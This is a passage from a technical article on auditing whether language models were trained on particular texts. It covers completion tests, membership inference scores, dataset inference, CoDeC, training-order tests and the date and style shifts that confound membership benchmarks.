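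The 82% also depends on the test's mix of passages, half of which were seen. The figures imply that the method flagged about 14% of the unseen passages. If only one in ten of a tester's texts were seen, about two thirds of the flags would be wrong.

### How often completion tests are wrong

Anand measured both kinds of error in completion tests on seven open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The texts were MATH-500, a public set of 500 math problems, and 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American math competition. The AIME problems served as unseen texts, although three of the models may have been trained on the 2025 problems. The test flagged a problem as memorized if the ROUGE-L score was at least 0.75.

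When the models got the first 60% of an AIME problem, the test wrongly flagged 2.1% of cases with ROUGE-L (6.7% for the worst model) and none with exact match. With the first 80%, the false positive rate rose to 13.1% with ROUGE-L and 8.6% with exact match. AIME problems typically end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that remains after the first 80%. Exact match still flagged 6.2% of cases on the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models.

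The number of words left also made a large difference on MATH-500. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the test flagged 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left, but 5.5% of those with 25 or more. For the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, it flagged none of the longer endings. Anand recommends leaving at least 15 words and giving the model no more than 60% of the text. Many human texts in self-recognition tests are too short for this. For example, giving the model 60% of a 25-word, one-sentence BBC summary leaves only ten words.

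Anand also compared each model with models from other families, and kept a flag only if the others mostly failed on the same problem. This reduced the flagged share of MATH-500 from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and to at most 1.6% for the models outside its family. The remaining flags suggest that Qwen2.5 had learned something about these problems that the others hadn't. But the comparison also removes flags for anything that all the models have memorized, which makes it less useful for famous texts.

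The evidence on false negatives is less direct. An earlier study found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of each. DeepSeek later trained a reasoning model on top of it, and after comparison with other model families, the test flagged only 1.6% of the problems for this newer model. The newer model may still benefit from its predecessor's exposure to the problems even though it no longer recites them, but Anand points out that the result doesn't prove this.

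For Olmo 3, Anand used OLMo 2's training data as a stand-in because nobody had indexed Olmo 3's. The test flagged 1 of the 28 problems with a matching passage in the web data and 16 of the 163 with no match at all. If the flags reflected memory, we would expect a higher rate among the problems with a match, so predictable endings are a better explanation.

### Prediction or memory?

To find out how many correct completions come from prediction alone, a tester needs similar texts that the model can't have seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, half from its training data and half from entries dated after the training cutoff.

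| Length of the ending | Exact completions, seen passages | Exact completions, unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Prediction alone would account for about 24% of the apparent recitations of short endings (1.84/7.54), but almost none of the long ones. The model completed the long ending of only one supposedly unseen passage, and that passage turned out to be in the training data. Testing with longer endings therefore identifies fewer memorized texts, but each match is much stronger evidence of memorization.

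If no suitable unseen texts exist, one can compare how probable an ending is after its own opening with how probable it is in general, as Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh propose in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026). This test would not count "Find m+n" as memorized, because it fits almost any AIME problem. But some endings are predictable only from their own opening, for example when the last words repeat a quantity the problem has already defined. The test would count these as memorized even if the model had never seen them. Such endings seem to be common, since Anand found that the style shared by all the problems explained only 21% of the flags.

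A model can also complete a text when its training data contains no exact copy of it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Ken Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete from the first 25 tokens. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of the sequences. Some had near-duplicates in the data, some overlapped with it in shorter pieces, and others followed a simple pattern such as counting. When the researchers also deleted approximate copies, the figure fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with OLMo 2 1B and reports that many of the sequences the model could complete were software licenses and other boilerplate.

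Cooper and colleagues object that training on a near-duplicate of a text is in effect training on the text itself. This disagreement matters for defining "in the training data", but less for testing AI text detection. If a scoring model can complete a BBC summary because it trained on a slightly different version, it will also assign the original a high probability, which biases the test in the same way as training on the original would.

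### Why failure to recite proves little

A text can be much more probable than an unseen one and still be too improbable for the model to recite. Cooper and colleagues showed this with books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B. For each book, they calculated the probability of every 50-token passage given the 50 tokens before it, then did the same for a newer book by the same author that the model couldn't have seen. They first removed quotations of older works from the newer books, such as the lines from Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*. A passage counted as memorized if it was more probable than every remaining passage in the newer book.

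By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A completion test would therefore miss most of the memorized text, although the text's higher probability could still mislead a likelihood-based detector. A model can also show almost no sign of having seen a text. *Killer Instinct* was in the training data too, but only one of its passages was more probable than the most probable passage in the newer book.

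Companies can also prevent their models from reciting. In its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times presented a hundred articles as evidence that GPT-4 had memorized its journalism. When Ravichander and colleagues prompted the models with the openings of those articles in May 2024, the models no longer reproduced the text exactly. The researchers suspect that further training or an output filter was responsible. Either way, the articles may still have been familiar to the models.

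### When the AI text is the human text

The model that writes the AI texts needs the same audit, because it may continue a memorized text with the author's own words. The same passage then appears in the test twice, labeled once as human and once as AI. In a paired test where 10% of the AI texts are exact copies, no detector can be expected to score above 95%, since it can only guess on those pairs. In a self-recognition test, a model that correctly attributes a copied passage to Dickens would be marked wrong, because the passage is labeled as the model's own.

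*RepreGuard* raises this problem but tests for it only in human texts. Its detector correctly classified 95.8% of 2,000 Reddit posts from 2025, which were newer than the scoring model's training data. This is good evidence that the detector can classify human texts the model hasn't seen, but it doesn't show whether any of the AI texts were copies.

To catch copies, the tester can compare each continuation with the rest of the human text it came from:

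1. Keep only the words that the model generated, and remove the opening it was given.
2. Split them into 13-token sequences and calculate the share that also appears in the human text.
3. Read every pair with an overlap of 20% or more, and remove those in which the model recited the original.

Removing the opening before measuring overlap is essential. A 30-token opening contains 18 sequences of 13 tokens, and the opening plus a 50-token continuation contains 68. Leaving the opening in would make the overlap at least 26% even if the model had copied nothing.

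This check can miss a recitation with a few changed words, just as a corpus search can miss an edited copy. The tester can also calculate the ROUGE-L score between each continuation and the true ending, and compare it with the same continuation's scores against the endings of other texts of the same kind. A much higher score for the true ending is a reason to read that pair too.

The model may also drift into a different text it has memorized. A corpus search can detect this, but a comparison with the original can't. In the infini-gram study, Liu and colleagues found that when Llama 2 70B always chose the most probable token, its texts shared longer stretches with the Pile than human texts did. With nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the more probable tokens, the matches were about as long as in human writing. Random sampling should therefore reduce copying, though it won't prevent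 a model from reciting a passage it has memorized.

### What to report

An audit report should state which corpus the tester searched, which thresholds they used, what share of the texts they found and what share they couldn't check. The last figure can be large. When Anand searched OLMo 2's training data for a 25-word passage from the middle of each MATH-500 problem, 35% of the searches found a match. But only 219 of the 500 problems were long enough for such a passage, so the search left 56% of them unchecked. Here is what a report might contain, with invented numbers:

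| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct, 4.6 trillion tokens |
| Search | 13-token sequences, with and without line breaks |
| Human texts | 1,000 |
| Overlap of 80% or more | 150 (15%) |
| Overlap from 20% to below 80% | 210 (21%) |
| Overlap below 20% | 600 (60%) |
| Too short to check | 40 (4%) |
| AI texts that recite their originals | 12 of 1,000, excluded from the test |

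A report on a closed model should give the prompt, the lengths of the opening and the ending, the scoring rule, and the results for both the test texts and the unseen comparison texts. It should count refusals separately, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model has memorized the text. If the model reproduces long endings for 30 of 1,000 test texts and for none of the comparison texts, the report can say that those 30 were very probably in its training data. The status of the other 970 is unknown, so the report shouldn't list them as unseen.

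## Estimating from a model's probabilities whether it saw the texts

A model that can't recite a text may still give it a higher probability because the text was in its training data. Membership tests look for this smaller effect. Most turn the model's token probabilities into one score per text and classify the text as seen if the score passes a threshold. These tests work on open models, but they work on closed models only if the provider reveals the probabilities of words that the user supplies.

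### What goes into each score

Let ℓₜ be the log-probability that the model assigns to token t of a text, given the tokens before it. The loss L is the average of −ℓₜ over all T tokens and equals the logarithm of the text's perplexity. Most of the scores below compare the loss, or part of it, with an estimate of how predictable the text would be to a model that hadn't seen it.

| Method | Score | Value that suggests "seen" | What the tester needs |
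|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | L(x) | low | the probability of each token |
| Reference model | L(x) − L_ref(x) | low | the same from a second model |
| Zlib | T · L(x) / compressed size of x | low | the probability of each token |
| Min-K% | average of the lowest k% of the ℓₜ | high | the probability of each token |
| Min-K%++ | average of the lowest k% of (ℓₜ − μₜ)/σₜ | high | the probability of every possible token at each position |
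| Neighbors | L(x) − average loss of altered copies | low | token probabilities and a model that makes the copies |
| ReCaLL | log-probability of x after a prefix / log-probability of x alone | high | token probabilities and some texts known to be unseen |
| LiRA | density of L(x) if seen / density if unseen | high | the means to train many similar models |

Papers differ in their sign conventions, so anyone who copies a formula should check whether a high or a low score means "seen". Koike and colleagues, for example, write Min-K% with the opposite sign to the one in the table. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, use the table's sign but state that a low score indicates a seen text, apparently by mistake.

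### Loss, and two corrections for easy texts

The plain loss test is weak because some texts are easy for any model to predict. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes sorting 200,000 of GPT-2's outputs by perplexity. The lowest-perplexity outputs included texts that GPT-2 had memorized, such as the MIT software license, but also many false positives, such as repetitive text. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, explain that a text's difficulty usually affects its loss far more than training on it does. The test is therefore better at ruling texts out than at confirming that the model saw them.

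Subtracting the loss under a reference model should remove these differences in difficulty. If a text has a loss of 2.5 under the model in question and 2.9 under the reference, the difference of −0.4 suggests that the model saw it. A repetitive list with a loss of 0.8 under both models no longer stands out. But the reference model must have been trained on the same kind of writing and not on the texts themselves. If it saw them too, the subtraction also cancels the effect of having seen them, which makes the method a poor choice for famous texts.

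Mattern and colleagues measured how the choice of reference model affects detection. They trained a small GPT-2 on 60,000 news summaries and tested it on these and 60,000 others, setting each threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen summaries. Using loss alone, the test identified 3.5% of the summaries the model had seen. With the original GPT-2 as the reference, it identified 4.2%, and with a model trained on news summaries from other categories, 4.9%. The figure rose to 18.9% only when the reference model had trained on other summaries from the same categories and source, and testers can rarely arrange to have such a model.

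A tester can use zlib, a standard compression program, instead of a second model. Zlib shortens a file mainly by replacing repeated strings, so repetitive text tends to compress to a smaller size. Suppose a page that repeats one line has a total loss of 50 and compresses to 60 bytes, while an ordinary paragraph has a total loss of 250 and compresses to 300. Dividing loss by compressed size gives both a score of 0.83, so repetition alone no longer makes the page look seen. But a cliché and an original remark of the same length compress about equally well, so the cliché will still look more familiar. The score also needs the total loss, as in the table, because with the average loss per token, doubling a text's length would roughly halve its score, and long texts would look seen.

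### The least probable words

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, hypothesize that an unseen text tends to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, while a seen text contains fewer of them. Their score, Min-K%, averages only the lowest k% of the words' log-probabilities. They tried values of k from 10 to 50 and chose 20.

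Take a sentence of ten tokens with these log-probabilities:

−0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.5, −0.8, −1.0, −1.5, −2.0, −4.0, −6.0

The ten log-probabilities add up to −16.4, so the mean is −1.64 and the loss is 1.64. The lowest 20% are the last two, so the Min-20% score is (−4.0 − 6.0)/2 = −5.0. Now suppose we replace the token at −6.0, a rare surname, with a common one whose log-probability is −1.0. If the other tokens keep their probabilities, the mean rises by 0.5. The two lowest values are now −4.0 and −2.0, so the Min-20% score rises by 2.0, four times as much.

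For comparison, suppose the original sentence was in the training data, and this raised the log probabilities of its three least probable tokens from −6.0, −4.0 and −2.0 to −5.0, −3.5 and −1.5. The mean over the whole sentence rises by 0.2, about as much as after the single exposure in Huang's experiment.

| Version of the sentence | Mean | Min-20% |
|---|---|---|
| Rare name, unseen | −1.64 | −5.0 |
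| Rare name, seen | −1.44 | −4.25 |
| Common name, unseen | −1.14 | −3.0 |

The example shows why Min-K% can be more sensitive than the loss, since training on the sentence changes Min-K% by 0.75 and the loss by 0.2. But the score is also fragile, because the unseen sentence with the common name looks more like training data than the seen one on both measures. News summaries about little-known people could therefore look unseen, and summaries about presidents could look seen, whether or not the model trained on them.

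Min-K%++ corrects for this by comparing each token's log-probability with the model's whole distribution at that position. It subtracts μₜ, the average log-probability over all possible tokens weighted by their probabilities, and divides by σₜ, the standard deviation. After "The letter was signed by", no particular surname is likely, so μₜ might be −5.5 and σₜ 1.5. The rare name then scores (−6.0 + 5.5)/1.5 = −0.33, which is unremarkable. The token at −4.0 might come where the model gave another word a fairly high probability, with a μₜ of −1.0 and a σₜ of 1.0. It scores −3.0 and becomes the clearest outlier in the sentence.

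Neither version can distinguish an unusual word from a formatting accident such as a stray line break. In the arXiv abstracts with a line break about every 19 tokens, the breaks make up roughly 5% of all tokens. If the model assigns them low probabilities, they make up about a quarter of the least probable 20% of tokens, which are the ones used for the score. Short texts are also a problem, because the score for a one-sentence summary of 30 tokens uses only six of them. Shi, Ajith and colleagues found that detection improved with longer texts and larger models.

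Researchers are still developing this family of scores. *Gap-K%* (2026), for instance, uses the gap between the actual token and the model's top prediction.

### Altered copies and unfamiliar context

The neighbor test by Mattern and colleagues compares the model's loss on a text with its loss on slightly altered copies, instead of with a second model's loss. If the loss is 2.6 on the text and averages 2.9 on the copies, the model assigns the exact wording a higher probability, perhaps because the text was in its training data. The copies must mean nearly the same as the original, which is hard to achieve. If the last word of "The movie was great" is hidden, a language model may well fill the gap with "bad". Mattern and colleagues therefore gave BERT the original word with a random 70% of its internal representation deleted, and used the 100 best copies with one word replaced. In the news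 experiment, the test identified 8.3% of the summaries in the training data, more than any reference model did except the one trained on the same kind of summaries.

The detector DetectGPT uses the same formula, as Koike and colleagues point out. Fast-DetectGPT, the detector that did badly on imitations of novelists, also divides the gap by its standard deviation. The neighbor test assumes that the copies would be as natural as the original to a model that hadn't been trained on it. But good writers choose their words carefully, so a replacement is often slightly worse, and the original then has a lower loss even if the model hasn't memorized it. The test also takes about a hundred times as much computation as measuring plain loss.

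In *ReCaLL*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024) prefixed the text in question with one to twelve texts that the model is known not to have seen. They found that this prefix lowers the log-probability of seen texts more than that of unseen ones, perhaps because it disturbs what the model has memorized. A text's score is its log-probability with the prefix divided by its log-probability without it. If a seen text goes from −2.0 to −2.2 per token and an unseen one from −3.0 to −3.03, their scores are 1.10 and 1.01.

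The prefix is also ReCaLL's weak point. *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (2024) criticizes ReCaLL for assuming that some texts are known to be unseen, and the original experiments for taking those texts from the test set. If the unseen texts in the test are all recent, a prefix of recent texts may make them more predictable just by introducing the topic or the period. The score would then partly measure resemblance to the prefix. ReCaLL averaged an AUROC of about 0.90 on WikiMIA, a benchmark of old and new Wikipedia articles, but only 0.53 to 0.57 on MIMIR, where the seen and unseen texts are much more alike.

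### Retraining with and without the text

The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, is the usual standard for comparing cheaper tests. The tester trains many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts, so that for every text some of the models have seen it and the others haven't. (Mattern and colleagues use the same name for a comparison with a single reference model, which is much weaker.)

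Suppose a text has an average loss of 2.8 under the models that saw it and 3.0 under those that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. The model in question gives it a loss of 2.85. This is half a standard deviation from the first average and one and a half from the second. If the losses follow normal curves, the ratio of the two densities is

exp(−0.5²/2) / exp(−1.5²/2) = e ≈ 2.7

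so this loss is 2.7 times as probable if the model saw the text. An easy text gets no advantage, because the comparison is between two groups of models reading that same text.

Training the reference models takes a lot of compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They used 128 reference models for each attack, because 256 improved the AUROC by only 0.2%. Most testers could not train even one reference model for a large commercial model, and they also lack the training data.

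Even this method stayed below an AUROC of 0.7 on models trained for one pass on the amount of data considered optimal for their size, about 20 tokens per parameter. It did better with smaller training sets, reaching 0.75 on a model with 140 million parameters trained for one pass on about a million texts. When the researchers halved the optimal amount of data and trained on it for two passes, the AUROC for a small model rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Long texts and texts that came late in training were easier to identify. For many texts, the method's classification was close to random and could change with the order of the training batches.

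Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for one model, 713 were in its training data. None of them was practical to extract, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, and a completion test would have missed them all. The scores are useful for finding the texts a model is most likely to have seen, but they produce too many errors to establish that it saw any particular one. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends LiRA for ranking.

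Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit for tests that need less computation. The exact number may not hold for models hundreds of times larger, but if a simple probability score does far better than 0.7 on a model trained in one pass over a large collection, that is reason to suspect a problem with the comparison texts.

### Gradients

Since 2025, several groups have looked for stronger evidence in the model's gradients. A gradient shows how each parameter would have to change to make a text more or less probable. The changes that would make a text more probable should be smaller if the model has already learned it. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so these tests work only on open models or with the developer's help.

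Zhang and colleagues attach small additional matrices to the model and compute the gradients of these matrices for one text, without changing the model. They summarize each gradient matrix in eight numbers that describe how large the gradients are, where in the matrix they fall and how concentrated they are. A small classifier learns from labeled texts which patterns indicate that the model saw a text. With LLaMA-7B, a classifier trained on WikiMIA reached an AUROC of 0.96 on that collection. A classifier trained on a collection of arXiv papers scored only 0.66 on WikiMIA, and one trained on WikiMIA scored 0.68 on the arXiv papers. Most of what the classifier learned evidently applied to one collection only, so a tester would need labeled seen and unseen texts similar to the ones being tested.

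In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) take one training step that makes the text less probable and measure how far the model's internal state moves. Their AUROCs were between 0.90 and 1.00. However, they had first fine-tuned the models on the seen examples so that the models would memorize them strongly, and the unseen examples were questions with wrong answers or with answers about events after the models' pretraining. A classifier could therefore do well by recognizing answers that contradict what the model has learned or are too recent for it to have learned. The training step also contributed little, since the AUROC for Llama 3 on WikiMIA fell only from 0.96 to 0.95 without any of the measurements taken after it.

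### Why a set is easier to judge than a text

Researchers testing AI text detection or self-recognition often need to know only whether the model saw the BBC's summaries as a group, not whether it saw a particular one. Tests on whole sets can detect this from a signal that would be useless for a single text.

Suppose that having been in the training data raises a text's membership score by d standard deviations on average. We compare n suspect texts with n similar texts that are certainly unseen. The random error of each average shrinks with the square root of n, so the difference between the averages, measured in units of its own random error, is

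z = d · √(n/2)

Values above 2 rarely occur by chance. The table uses a d of 0.2, which for single texts corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.56. The last column assumes the model saw none of the texts, but the suspect ones score 0.05 standard deviations higher for another reason, such as containing more common names.

| Texts in each set | z from a memory effect of 0.2 | z from a bias of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
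| 1 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 400 | 2.8 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 3.5 |

The weak memory signal is convincing with 400 texts. With 10,000, the bias also becomes convincing, although it is a quarter the size and has nothing to do with training. Adding texts reduces random error but does not remove a systematic difference between the sets. If the bias were 0.2, as large as the memory effect, the two would be indistinguishable however many texts were tested.

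If the model saw only half of the suspect texts, the average effect falls to 0.1, and the tester needs four times as many texts for the same z. A high z therefore doesn't show what share of the texts the model saw. The calculation assumes the texts are independent, so 400 passages from four books provide much less evidence than 400 separate articles.

### Dataset inference

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) combines many membership scores. The tester calculates every score for the suspect texts and for a held-out set of texts of the same kind that the model has certainly not seen. The tester then fits a linear regression on part of each set to weight the scores, applies those weights to the remaining texts, and compares the two groups with a t-test. With 1,000 data points, the method distinguished the training portions of the Pile from its validation portions for Pythia-12B, with p-values always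 below 0.1. That threshold is lenient, since one in ten comparisons between two unseen sets would pass it by chance.

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) applies the same procedure to single documents by treating each document's paragraphs as the set. For fewer than 30 passages, it replaces the t-test with the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores and doesn't require them to follow a normal distribution.

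The regression gives weight to anything that separates the two sets, so the held-out texts must differ from the suspect ones only in being unseen. An author might have unpublished drafts that qualify, but someone testing a public benchmark usually has nothing comparable. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating the held-out texts with a language model. AI texts differ from human ones anyway, so the method trains one classifier on the wording alone and another on both the wording and the membership scores. The method classifies the suspect texts as training data only if the second classifier separates the sets better than the first.

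This correction fails when wording alone makes it too easy to tell the synthetic texts from the real ones. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested the method on sets about the size of a typical benchmark. The classifier that used only the wording had AUROCs above 0.78, and adding the membership scores improved it by almost nothing. The method reached the right verdict in 12 of 32 cases and missed nearly every set that the model had trained on. When the generator had much more text to learn from, the synthetic texts became nearly indistinguishable from the real ones and most of the problem disappeared, but a tester with a few hundred human texts is unlikely to have enough for this.

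*Excess Separability* (2026) trains probes on a model's internal activations instead of using its output probabilities. It presents the method as a test for sets of texts, on the grounds that membership in the training data is close to undetectable for single texts.

### CoDeC: do examples from the same set help?

Contamination Detection via Context, or CoDeC, doesn't need a held-out set. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, use the fact that a few examples usually help a model predict more text of the same kind. If the model already knows the set, the examples teach it little and may disturb its memory. The test has four steps:

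1. Calculate the average log-probability of each text on its own.
2. Put one or more other texts from the same set in front of it and calculate the average again, for the original text only.
3. Subtract the first value from the second.
4. Report the share of texts for which the difference is negative.

If the examples make 850 of 1,000 texts less probable, the score is 85%. ReCaLL also adds a prefix, but its prefix must consist of texts the model is known not to have seen.

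Zawalski and colleagues tested 13 open models whose training data is public. The seen sets came from that data, and the unseen sets were benchmarks, news and websites published after the training cutoff. The CoDeC score separated seen from unseen sets with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.90 for Zlib, 0.79 for Min-K% and 0.76 for loss. These figures are for whole sets and don't measure how well the methods classify single texts. About 100 texts were enough for a stable score. The paper treats scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen sets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, either because they closely resembled the training data or because their texts were so varied that the examples didn't help.

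The seen and unseen sets differed in more than exposure, and an example should help especially on a benchmark with a rigid question format. Following the same set through training gives better evidence. When the researchers fine-tuned four models on various sets, the scores always rose above 90%, even for sets the models hadn't seen before fine-tuning.

It is less clear what CoDeC's score measures. In the training of OLMo 7B, the scores of the seen sets were close to their final values after 10,000 of 477,000 steps, or about 2% of training. The model can't have seen most of the texts in those sets by then, so CoDeC must have been responding largely to familiarity with the kind of text. Zawalski and colleagues also say that a high score doesn't prove that a set was in the training data. This makes CoDeC less useful for deciding whether the model has memorized the summaries, but it is still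 useful for a self-recognition test, where familiarity with the BBC's style can also raise the score.

Zawalski and colleagues recommend comparing several models on the same set, which would be a sensible check on Ministral's odd result. If the BBC summaries had a much higher CoDeC score with Ministral than with the Llama models, it would be more likely that the result came from Ministral's greater familiarity with the summaries.

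### Tests that use the training order

Any difference in style between two sets of texts can distort the results of the methods above. A test based on training order avoids this problem because developers usually shuffle their data, and a text's position in a random order is unrelated to its style or difficulty. If texts from late in training have higher probabilities than texts from early on, the model must have retained some trace of the later texts.

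*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) develops such a test to find out whether one model derives from another. The test ranks the training texts by position and by log-probability, then calculates the correlation between the two rankings. For an unrelated model, the expected correlation is zero and its random variation is known exactly, so the p-values are reliable. Subtracting the log-probability under an independent reference model removes much of the variation in the texts' difficulty, which reduced the number of texts needed about tenfold.

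The effect is tiny, with correlations typically between 0.001 and 0.1. Potts, a coauthor, links it to the fading seen in Huang's experiment, since memorization of texts from late in training has had less time to fade. An earlier study of Pythia found that recited passages were spread evenly over the training run. Potts suspects that the study did not detect the pattern because its strict definition of memorization counted near misses as complete failures.

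For n texts, a correlation of ρ is roughly ρ√n standard errors from zero. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore about 0.2 standard errors from zero with 500 texts, which is no evidence, and 10 standard errors from zero with a million. Kuditipudi and colleagues had up to a million sequences and obtained p-values of at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six of more than 40 models derived from Pythia and OLMo. With a comparison set of a few hundred human texts, the test would work only if the correlation were near the top of the usual range.

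The test also requires the training order, and someone who has that already knows which texts were in the data. It is more useful for a model of unknown origin. If the test shows that the model derives from OLMo, the model has inherited OLMo's exposure to the training texts, and the tester can search OLMo's published data for the human texts. The test can also reveal errors in documentation. EleutherAI describes pythia-2.8b-deduped as trained on the deduplicated Pile, but the order test indicates that it was trained on the version with duplicates (p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰). Anyone who relied on the documentation would have searched the wrong corpus and underestimated how often the model had seen the repeated texts.

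## Checking that a membership test measures membership

Researchers check a membership test by trying it on texts that a model is known to have been trained on and texts that it is known not to have been trained on. If the two sets also differ in date, topic or format, the test can separate them by those differences without detecting whether the model was trained on them. An audit that relies on the membership test then has the same kind of confound as the detection test it was meant to check.

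### Old texts against new ones

The easiest way to get the two sets is to split texts by date. WikiMIA, the benchmark on which ReCaLL did so well, uses Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 as seen texts and articles from 2023 or later as unseen ones. A model trained between those dates on Wikipedia has probably seen the first set and can't have seen the second.

Suppose a model's training data ends in 2020, and we compare an article about a 2014 election with one about a 2023 chatbot. The newer article contains names and terms that don't appear in the training data, so it has a higher loss. But the 2014 article would probably have the lower loss even if it weren't in the training data, because many other pages there discuss 2014. A loss test can therefore do well on WikiMIA just by separating old topics from new ones.

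In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five membership tests on the Pythia models, taking seen and unseen texts from the Pile's training and test portions. No test exceeded an AUROC of 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code. On Wikipedia, with the largest model, the loss test scored 0.516 and the comparison with a reference model scored 0.579. When they replaced the unseen articles with ones from August 2023 or later, the same two tests on the same model scored 0.680 and 0.796.

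The newer articles may be easier to tell apart from the training data because they share fewer phrases with it. Wikipedia articles in the Pile's held-out set shared over 30% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, compared with 13.9% for the newer articles.

### Classifiers that never consult the model

A blind baseline is a classifier built to separate texts the model was trained on from texts it wasn't, without using the model. If the two sets differ only in whether the model was trained on them, the classifier can't do better than guessing.

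Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built classifiers that don't use the model at all for eight published benchmarks, and each one beat the best reported membership test. On WikiMIA, with each method set to wrongly flag 5% of the unseen texts, the best membership test identified 43.2% of the seen ones. Checking the latest date mentioned in each text identified 52.3%, and a classifier that counts words identified 94.7%.

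In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently tried a word-count classifier on six benchmarks and found a shift in every one. The classifier's AUROC was 0.99 on WikiMIA, where the most useful words were years, and about 0.6 on the benchmarks with the smallest shifts.

Some of the differences would be hard to anticipate. One benchmark used Project Gutenberg books first published between 1850 and 1910, so the seen and unseen books were of similar age. But Project Gutenberg had added the unseen books later, after changing the ending of a link in its standard preface from ".htm" to ".html". Using clues like this, Das and colleagues identified 55.1% of the seen books while wrongly flagging 1% of the unseen ones. The best membership test identified 18.8% at the same error rate. Meeus and colleagues cut off the first and last tenth of each book to remove such template text, and their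 classifier still had an AUROC of 0.89. The later uploads contained fewer slurs and fewer old spellings such as "mediæval".

Choosing texts from just before and just after the training cutoff reduces the problem. For arXiv papers from February and March 2023, the word-count classifier's AUROC was only 0.534. But Das and colleagues found differences even across that one month. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which came out that month, or a leftover term from a conference template.

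Researchers have kept publishing benchmarks with this flaw. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe shifts in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it examined, again based on classifiers that don't use the model.

### Why cleaning up afterwards can backfire

A random split of one collection avoids the date problem, but the unseen half may still share long passages with the training data. Removing the unseen texts that overlap most can create a new shift, because the texts that remain are unusual. In a strict version of MIMIR, which limits the overlap in seven-word sequences to 20%, the blind classifier of Meeus and colleagues, which ignores the model, had an AUROC of 0.78 on medical papers, up from 0.48 without the filter. Duan and colleagues found that a similar filter raised the AUROC of the loss test on medical papers from 0.51 to 0.78, so the test did no better than the blind classifier.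 MIMIR's milder 80% filter caused a clear shift only for GitHub code.

Removing duplicates can also distort the sets. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, give the example of two identical rare documents. Deduplication leaves only one if both land in the training portion, but keeps both if they land in the test portion, because the filter compares test documents only with the training data. The correct method is to deduplicate the whole collection before splitting it, which is impossible once the model has been trained.

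Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the training order. Pythia's developers shuffled the training texts and saved copies of the models during training. For a copy saved at step 97,000 of 143,000, texts used before that step are seen and later ones are unseen, so chance alone decided which set each text fell into. Four blind classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on these sets. Six membership tests on five model sizes scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.025, so a very weak effect could have gone unnoticed.

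The result for the largest of the five models, with 2.8 billion parameters, may be meaningless for another reason. The order test by Kuditipudi and colleagues indicated that this model was trained on the version of the Pile with duplicates, contrary to its documentation. If so, a split based on the documented order would label many texts wrongly, and no test could do well. That would fit an earlier observation by Duan and colleagues that membership tests on this model stayed near chance throughout training, while tests on the other models didn't.

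### OLMo-Detect

OLMo-Detect, published in October 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to match the two sets. Shi and colleagues built it from the open training data of OLMo 2. It covers nine kinds of text from three stages of training: pretraining, a shorter middle stage on more selective data, and post-training.

Shi and colleagues collected the unseen texts first, from the same sources as the training data. Some came from held-out portions, and others were texts that OLMo's developers had left out. Where the developers had kept only texts above a quality threshold, Shi and colleagues took unseen texts from just below it and seen texts from just above it. The unseen texts that passed their 20% overlap filter overlapped with the training data by 5.31% on average.

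A computer search then chose the seen texts. It started with a random selection and tried ten million swaps of one text for another, mostly keeping those that brought the word frequencies, and the dates where available, closer to those of the unseen set. Both sets had to contain the same number of texts and almost the same number of tokens. For academic papers, the average dates of the two sets were one day apart. On the finished sets, a word-count classifier had an average AUROC of 0.50, and its AUROC for each kind of text was within 0.02 of that.

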